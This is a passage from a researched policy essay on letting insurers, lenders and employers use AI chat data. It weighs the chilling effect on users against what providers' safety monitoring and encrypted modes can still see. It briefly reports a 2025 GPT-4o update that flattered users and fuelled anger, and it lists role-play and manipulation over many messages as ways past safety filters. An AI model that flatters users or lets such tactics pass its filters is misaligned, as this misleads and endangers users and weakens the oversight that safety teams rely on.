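American results are similar. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published figures from the online lender Upstart, whose model also considered education and employment. The model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one would have, with average interest rates 16% lower. These figures are weaker evidence than the German study because Upstart supplied them itself and compared its model with a hypothetical alternative.

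The closest evidence on chats comes from text that borrowers wrote for lenders. Oded Netzer, Alain Lemaire and Michal Herzenstein analysed more than 120,000 loan requests on the American website Prosper and found that the wording helped to predict default, even after accounting for financial information. People who later defaulted were more likely to mention their family, God or hardship, and to plead for help. Chats could plausibly help to predict default too. But a model that lowers someone's score for mentioning God is using religion, which Article 18 forbids, and one that lowers it for mentioning hardship will often be penalising illness. Prosper's borrowers also knew that lenders would read what they wrote. If people knew the same about their chats, they could ask an assistant to help them sound reliable.

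Bank transactions give lenders a less intrusive way to judge people without a credit record. The American research group FinRegLab studied data from six lenders that used applicants' bank transactions, and found that these predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores and added information that the scores lacked. Since 2018, EU payment law has let people share their bank data with licensed firms. This data shows income and regular bills, which the consumer credit directive tells lenders to examine. It can also reveal sensitive facts, such as payments to a clinic or a trade union, which lenders have to filter out. An immigrant with a year of salary and rent payments can use them to show a lender that she pays on time, which she couldn't do with a year of conversations about budgeting.

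## Candour with assistants and what safety teams can see

People who thought an insurer, lender or employer might read their chats could leave things out or stop asking, and would get worse advice as a result. Providers, researchers and regulators would also lose some of the information from real use that shows how an assistant behaves and what harm it may cause. The size of these losses is uncertain, because researchers have mostly studied related questions, such as how people feel about sharing their chats at all.

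### How people rate the sharing of their chats

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each read 30 short scenarios in which somebody obtained their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate this was and how much it would concern them on a 100-point scale. The scenarios varied at random in seven ways: who received the chats, in which country, for what purpose, which conversations they got, whether the user had agreed or known, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether anyone had removed identifying details. The seven possible recipients included an insurance company, a hospital, a government agency and a big technology company.

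Participants generally disliked the sharing, with average ratings of 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. The recipient made no detectable difference. Concern was 1.3 points higher for an insurance company than for a hospital, which could easily be chance. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details had small effects. Appropriateness ratings were about four points lower when chats were taken without telling the user than when the user was asked first, and two points lower when identifying details were left in.

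The study doesn't show that people are unconcerned about insurers seeing their chats, because it didn't ask about underwriting. Its eight purposes included training AI models, personalizing ads, assessing mental health and fighting terrorism, but not underwriting, lending or hiring, and its recipients included no lender or employer. Because the details varied independently, a participant could read that an insurance company wanted their chats to fight terrorism, but never that it wanted them to set a premium. With 9,000 scenario ratings, the researchers would probably have noticed if insurers had caused more than three or four points of extra concern for the purposes they did test.

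Among the same people, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their personal finances and 27% their mental health. They rated chats as more sensitive than emails or social media posts, and on average they doubted that their chats would stay private.

This gap between worry and behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks. "Health or wellness" covers a question about stretching as well as one about a drinking problem, and the survey didn't ask what people had left out of their chats. It also recruited only ChatGPT users, so it excluded people who avoided chatbots altogether because they were worried.

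### What makes people confide in a chatbot

People can feel more comfortable opening up to a chatbot that says it will forget them. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had online participants talk to a chatbot on two separate days, once about loneliness and lost relationships and once about hobbies. The chatbot introduced itself to some participants as a friendly stranger that wouldn't remember them, and to the rest as a companion that would remember and get to know them. When loneliness came first, people with the "stranger" felt more comfortable opening up. When hobbies came first, that difference disappeared and people enjoyed the "companion" more.

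The researchers recorded every message in both versions, partly to fix technical faults, but didn't read them. Both versions were equally private, so the extra comfort came from how the chatbot described itself. If a reassuring description can make people more comfortable, news that insurers read chats could presumably make them less comfortable, though the experiment didn't test that. It also measured how people felt rather than what they revealed.

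People can confide in a chatbot without believing that it cares about them. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American users in the summer of 2025. Most thought that a chatbot couldn't share their feelings or care about them. But because its replies were helpful and fitted the details of their situation, they told it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have. The researchers had selected people who had already felt some empathy from a chatbot, so other users may be more guarded.

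A chatbot's design can lead people to disclose more. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that chatbots built to extract personal details got people to reveal significantly more. It also reports a significant gap between people's awareness of the risk and what they disclosed.

Reminding people about privacy as they write seems to make them more careful. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), ten computer science students used a copy of ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as drafting emails and summarizing documents. In the first session, they concentrated on the task and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever a message contained details such as a name, address or social security number, and offered to remove or disguise them.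 The students then took more protective steps, including some that the panel hadn't suggested. Some of the change could be due to practice, since the panel always came in the second session. The personal details also belonged to invented people.

In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) ran a larger experiment in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a subject candidates might not want to discuss in front of a recruiter. Some participants couldn't change their transcripts afterwards, some could edit them freely, and some got suggestions from an AI model that marked identifying details and proposed vaguer wording, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". The suggestions reduced identifying details, and the answers stayed about as relevant and clear. Free editing sometimes increased identifying details, because people added personal information as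 they explained themselves. All three groups felt similarly in control.

Leaving some details out of a conversation makes little difference to a safety team. The team doesn't need the name of Marta's warehouse to judge whether an assistant gave her bad advice about lifting. But her name is still on her account even if she removes names from her messages. If she is afraid of an insurer that could obtain both the messages and the account details, she has to leave out her back pain.

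The people who confide most may be those with the fewest alternatives. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Those with fewer close friends and relatives reported more willingness to disclose personal information to chatbots, though the association was weak. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) covers 21 people who had used chatbots for mental health support, one of whom lived in a rural area with few therapists. These participants tended to feel that the benefits outweighed the downsides. If fear drove people like these away from chatbots, some would have nobody else to ask.

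### Signs that people hold back

Searches up to early December 2026 found no study that directly tested whether fear of insurers, lenders or employers changes what people tell an assistant. Many writers assume that it would, which is plausible. Christakis predicts that users who are uncertain about confidentiality will either censor themselves and avoid the most valuable uses, or reveal too much under false assumptions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, predicts that without privacy protections people would be "chilled" in using AI to learn and seek help.

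Researchers could fairly easily test whether people are less candid with an assistant when insurers might see the conversations. They could give two groups the same assistant, tell one group that insurers might have access, and count how often each group mentioned illness. The nearest equivalent is the Australian bowel cancer study, in which many more people declined their genetic results after a warning about insurance.

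William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots, and 56% said they had at some point avoided health care because they feared losing the medical certificate they need to fly. The online survey was voluntary, so worried pilots may be over-represented. Pilots also have more reason for fear than most workers, because a diagnosis can ground them. Still, the survey shows that some people hide health problems from doctors to protect their work, even though doctors have a duty of confidentiality that chatbots don't.

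The best-known evidence of self-censorship online comes from 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by the US government. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies of the effects. Jonathon Penney found that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after the documents were published. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches also fell for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the government. In a later survey by Penney, most respondents said that knowing about government monitoring would make them more careful about what they searched for.

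The first two studies measured what people did, which makes them more useful than surveys of what people say they would do. But they compared traffic before and after a news event, without a group that hadn't heard the news. The articles Penney studied covered subjects related to terrorism, and interest in these may have been unusually high after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 and would then have fallen even without the news.

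Marthews and Tucker found that in the United States, searches fell mainly for terms that might interest the government. People seem to have changed their searches according to who they feared was reading them. If people feared insurers in the same way, they would stop mentioning symptoms and drinking to assistants but keep asking about recipes and spreadsheets, so the total number of chats would hardly change.

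Some chatbot users already change their behaviour to protect their privacy. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues describe earlier interviews in which some ChatGPT users accepted the privacy risks for the benefits, some removed personal details by hand, and some avoided certain tasks. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, reports that some participants switched to temporary chats or to a service that didn't require an account. Participants who knew the most about how companies handle data weren't reliably the most worried or careful.

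### What providers learn from real conversations

Providers study real chats partly because they can't predict everything people will ask. Anthropic described one method, called Clio, in December 2024. An AI model summarizes each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries and gives each group a title. Staff then see how many people are asking about a subject without reading individual chats. Clio leaves out very small groups because they could identify a particular person.

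Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Clio also helped it find mistakes in its own safety filters, which had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs. This matters for job applicants because anyone who obtained those flags without the correction would have seen innocent people marked as suspicious.

In a study published in June 2025, Anthropic used the same kind of tool on about 4.5 million Claude conversations and classified 2.9% of them as seeking emotional support, personal advice or companionship. Zhang and colleagues found people seeking emotional or social support in 80.3% of the sessions that Character.AI users donated to them. The products are very different and the researchers defined support differently, so a regulator couldn't use a rate from one assistant to judge another.

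To detect individual abuse, Anthropic uses classifiers, models that check conversations as they happen. According to Christakis, it also summarises each account's conversations together, which can reveal patterns that no single chat would show, such as an automated influence campaign. Fear of insurers would probably have little effect on this work, because people who run such campaigns already have reasons to hide them.

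Work on mental distress depends much more on users' honesty. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. *The Arsonist's Smoke Detector*, an essay critical of OpenAI, rounds the second figure to 600,000 and treats the two groups as separate, although the same person could be in both. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the figures considerably.

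The estimates were still useful. OpenAI published them alongside an update meant to improve how ChatGPT responds in these conversations, and without real examples the company would have had to guess how people in distress write.

Some faults come to light through users rather than a provider's own monitoring. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered and agreed with users too readily. It withdrew the update within days, after users had posted examples online. Cao and colleagues recount that OpenAI later acknowledged the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". But public complaints work best for faults that people are willing to show to strangers. Someone whose chatbot encouraged them to hide a drinking problem from their doctor is unlikely to post the conversation.

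When users leave out information, someone reviewing the chat can also miss a fault in the assistant's reply. Suppose Marta asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her back but doesn't mention her antidepressant, because she doesn't want a record of it. Some antidepressants raise the risk of bleeding when taken with ibuprofen. The assistant might give advice that would be fine for somebody who takes nothing else, and a reviewer would see a sensible answer. Neither could know that the advice was dangerous for her.

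### How silence distorts the count

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, and 10,000 of them are at risk of harming themselves. At first they all say so in a chat, and the provider's software detects every one, so the provider measures a rate of 1%. Then a newspaper reports that life insurers have been buying chats, and 40% of the people at risk stop mentioning how they feel. The software now finds 6,000 people and the measured rate falls to 0.6%, although 10,000 people are still at risk.

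| Situation | People at risk | People who say so | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 40% stop saying so | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| 40% stop saying so and the number at risk grows by half | 15,000 | 9,000 | 0.9% |

In the last row, the measured rate is lower than at the start, but 5,000 more people are in danger. If the provider had released a new model that month, it might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model was helping.

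The measured rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of people at risk who still talk openly to the assistant. If the true rate is 1% and 60% of those people still do, the provider measures 0.6%. It could correct this by dividing by 0.6 if it knew the share, but to find that out it would have to ask the people who have stopped talking openly to it. If it guessed 80%, it would estimate 0.75% and miss a quarter of the people at risk. An anonymous survey run by someone else could improve the guess if people believed it was anonymous.

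Comparisons between countries would also be less reliable. Two countries might have the same true rate of distress, 1%, but only one forbids insurers to use chats. If 40% of the people at risk in the other country stop mentioning their distress to assistants, that country will appear to have much less of it. A regulator might then conclude from the figures that the protective law does nothing for people's mental health, or even harms it.

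These numbers are invented, and 40% may be far too high. If only 5% of people at risk fell silent, the measured rate would drop to 0.95%, a change so small that a slightly different detection method could hide it. The data would be more useful in that case, but 500 people would still have stopped asking for help.

### Whether people would keep talking anyway

The strongest reason to doubt a large effect is that people already worry about their chats and keep using chatbots anyway. Tran and colleagues' participants did, and so did many people in the interviews. Chatbots are free, available at night and less awkward to talk to than a receptionist. Someone with chest pain isn't likely to think much about life insurance before asking what the pain could mean.

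However, people's current behaviour reflects what they currently know. Christakis cites a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. There is also no known case of an insurer using general assistant chats to set a price, so people who ask about their health have no such example to deter them. Their behaviour after bad news is a better test. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 2.5 million posts on ChatGPT's Reddit forum, which found that users became more aware of privacy after security incidents and after OpenAI introduced features with questionable effects on privacy. This suggests that people are paying attention, though it doesn't show that they tell chatbots less.

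The effect is most likely to be small for now and larger after a scandal, mainly on the subjects the scandal involved. The Snowden studies are the best evidence for this guess.

### Whether police referrals deter people more

Some users may fear monitoring by AI providers more than they fear insurers. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman on a charge of making written threats after she told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. The woman reportedly said she used Claude as a diary.

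Not reporting a conversation to the police can also have terrible consequences. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI said it had found no credible and imminent plan, and it has since made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible.

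Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American AI companies to learn when the companies would report a user without a police request. In their reading, only OpenAI limited such reports to imminent threats of violence against others, and even OpenAI kept broader disclosure rights in its privacy policy. No company specified which facts would lead to a report or said it would tell the user afterwards. Christakis likewise notes that the public has almost no information on how many referrals there are or how often they are mistaken.

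Somebody with violent or suicidal thoughts would fear a police visit more immediately than a higher insurance premium. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, but the other companies' documents don't rule it out. Cheon and colleagues cite research in which fear of forced intervention led people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians, and they recommend sending such cases to crisis support instead. They leave to future surveys the question of whether users who know about referrals seek less help.

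This objection holds for some of the lost signal, but not for most of the subjects that interest insurers, lenders and employers. A ban on using chats in underwriting wouldn't reassure a person who fears the police, but nobody expects the police to care about Marta's back, her credit cards or her plan to leave the warehouse. The main overlap is suicidal thoughts, which people might keep quiet about for fear of the police or of a life insurer. Changing the insurance rules alone could achieve very little there.

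### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode", a clearly labelled option for the most sensitive subjects, starting with health. The provider would encrypt these conversations, delete them quickly, and not use them for training, advertising or routine human review. If the user agreed, the assistant could still remember their conditions, medicines and allergies, but only inside that mode, and the user could see and delete the record.

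One problem with Sealed Mode is that people would use it to hide abuse. Christakis answers that the assistant could refuse anything unrelated to health while in this mode. Automated checks could still scan for signs of imminent self-harm, and staff could read a conversation in rare cases that met written criteria, leaving a record that others could audit.

This would keep some of the oversight signal but weaken the promise to users. A user afraid of being reported would want to know the criteria for reporting. Limiting the mode to health also wouldn't prevent all misuse, since a person who wanted to poison somebody could ask about overdoses as if worried about their own tablets. Still, for Marta's questions about her back, the mode would offer most of the benefit with little loss of safety.

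### Assistants that the provider can't read

Meta went further in May 2026, when it announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to Meta AI in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app without Meta being able to read the conversation. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, call it the first real use of the idea behind Sealed Mode.

An AI model has to read a question to answer it, so ordinary encryption between two phones won't work. Meta instead runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a server whose hardware is meant to keep everyone else out, including Meta's administrators. Before sending a message, the user's phone checks that the environment is running the code Meta has publicly logged, then encrypts the message so that only the environment can open it. Another company, Fastly, relays the encrypted message so that Meta doesn't learn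 who sent it. Fastly can see the sender but not the contents. After the model replies, the environment erases the text.

The protection depends on the hardware and on the two companies not pooling what they know. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious, and Meta fixed those eight before launch. Researchers have broken similar hardware before. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in their EFF article, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, that this hardware hasn't resolved the conflict between AI and private messaging.

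Proton says that its assistant, Lumo, keeps no logs and that only the user's device can decrypt saved conversations. That would protect old chats from a thief or a court order to Proton. But Lumo's servers still have to process each question in readable form, so users depend on Proton to discard it as promised.

Incognito Chat would block several ways a chat could reach an insurer. Meta would have no chat log to sell, lose in a breach or produce in a lawsuit. Incognito Chat wouldn't help if Marta took screenshots, or if software on her employer's phone recorded the screen. It also keeps no memory of the conversation after she leaves, so she would have to tell it about her back again each time.

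### What safety teams would lose

Some safeguards still operate inside Incognito Chat. The model can refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers check prompts and replies. The assistant can also direct someone in distress to expert help or temporarily block a user who keeps trying to get round the rules. Meta's staff see none of this unless the user reports a conversation.

When the provider can't read the chats, safety filters have the same weak points as they do elsewhere. Christakis and Swire list ambiguous requests, new tricks, role-play that hides a real intention, and manipulation spread over many messages. These can get past the filters in an ordinary assistant too, but staff may later find them and fix the problem. Without access to the chats, the provider has to rely on reports from users, who may not know that anything went wrong. Someone whose delusion the assistant has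 encouraged for weeks would be especially unlikely to report it.

Encryption also gives a provider a legal advantage. Families have sued AI companies over suicides and violence, and Christakis and Swire explain that many of these claims depend on what the company knew or should have known. The more carefully a provider monitors its users, the more evidence it creates against itself. A provider that can't read chats is less exposed to such claims, although plaintiffs could still argue that it should have foreseen the harm when it designed the product. Meta would therefore benefit from encryption whether or not it sincerely wants to protect privacy.

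Sealed chats can distort the count of people at risk as badly as silence does. Suppose 100,000 of the same 1,000,000 users move to an encrypted mode, including 5,000 of the 10,000 at risk. The provider can then measure only the other 900,000, of whom 5,000 are at risk. The measured rate falls from 1% to about 0.56%, slightly below the 0.6% in the silence example.

The 5,000 people who moved to encrypted chats still tell the assistant how they feel, so it can suggest a helpline or encourage them to call a friend. It can't do that for someone who has stopped confiding in it. Encryption is therefore better than silence, but whether it is better than an ordinary chat depends on how many of those 5,000 would have spoken openly without it, which nobody has measured.

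Providers could see whether distress was rising in encrypted chats without reading them. The classifier inside the secure environment could count the conversations about suicide it detected each day, and the environment could release only that total, with a little random error added so that nobody could use it to work out what was in any one person's chat. The totals wouldn't show why distress had changed or whether the replies had helped, and any mistakes the classifier made would carry over into the counts.

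Volunteers could help with the rest by donating their chats. Zhang and colleagues obtained complete chat histories from 237 of their 1,131 participants, which gave them details that totals can't provide. But people who donate their chats are probably less afraid of exposure than people who choose an encrypted assistant, so the donated chats would include too few of the conversations that safety teams can no longer see.
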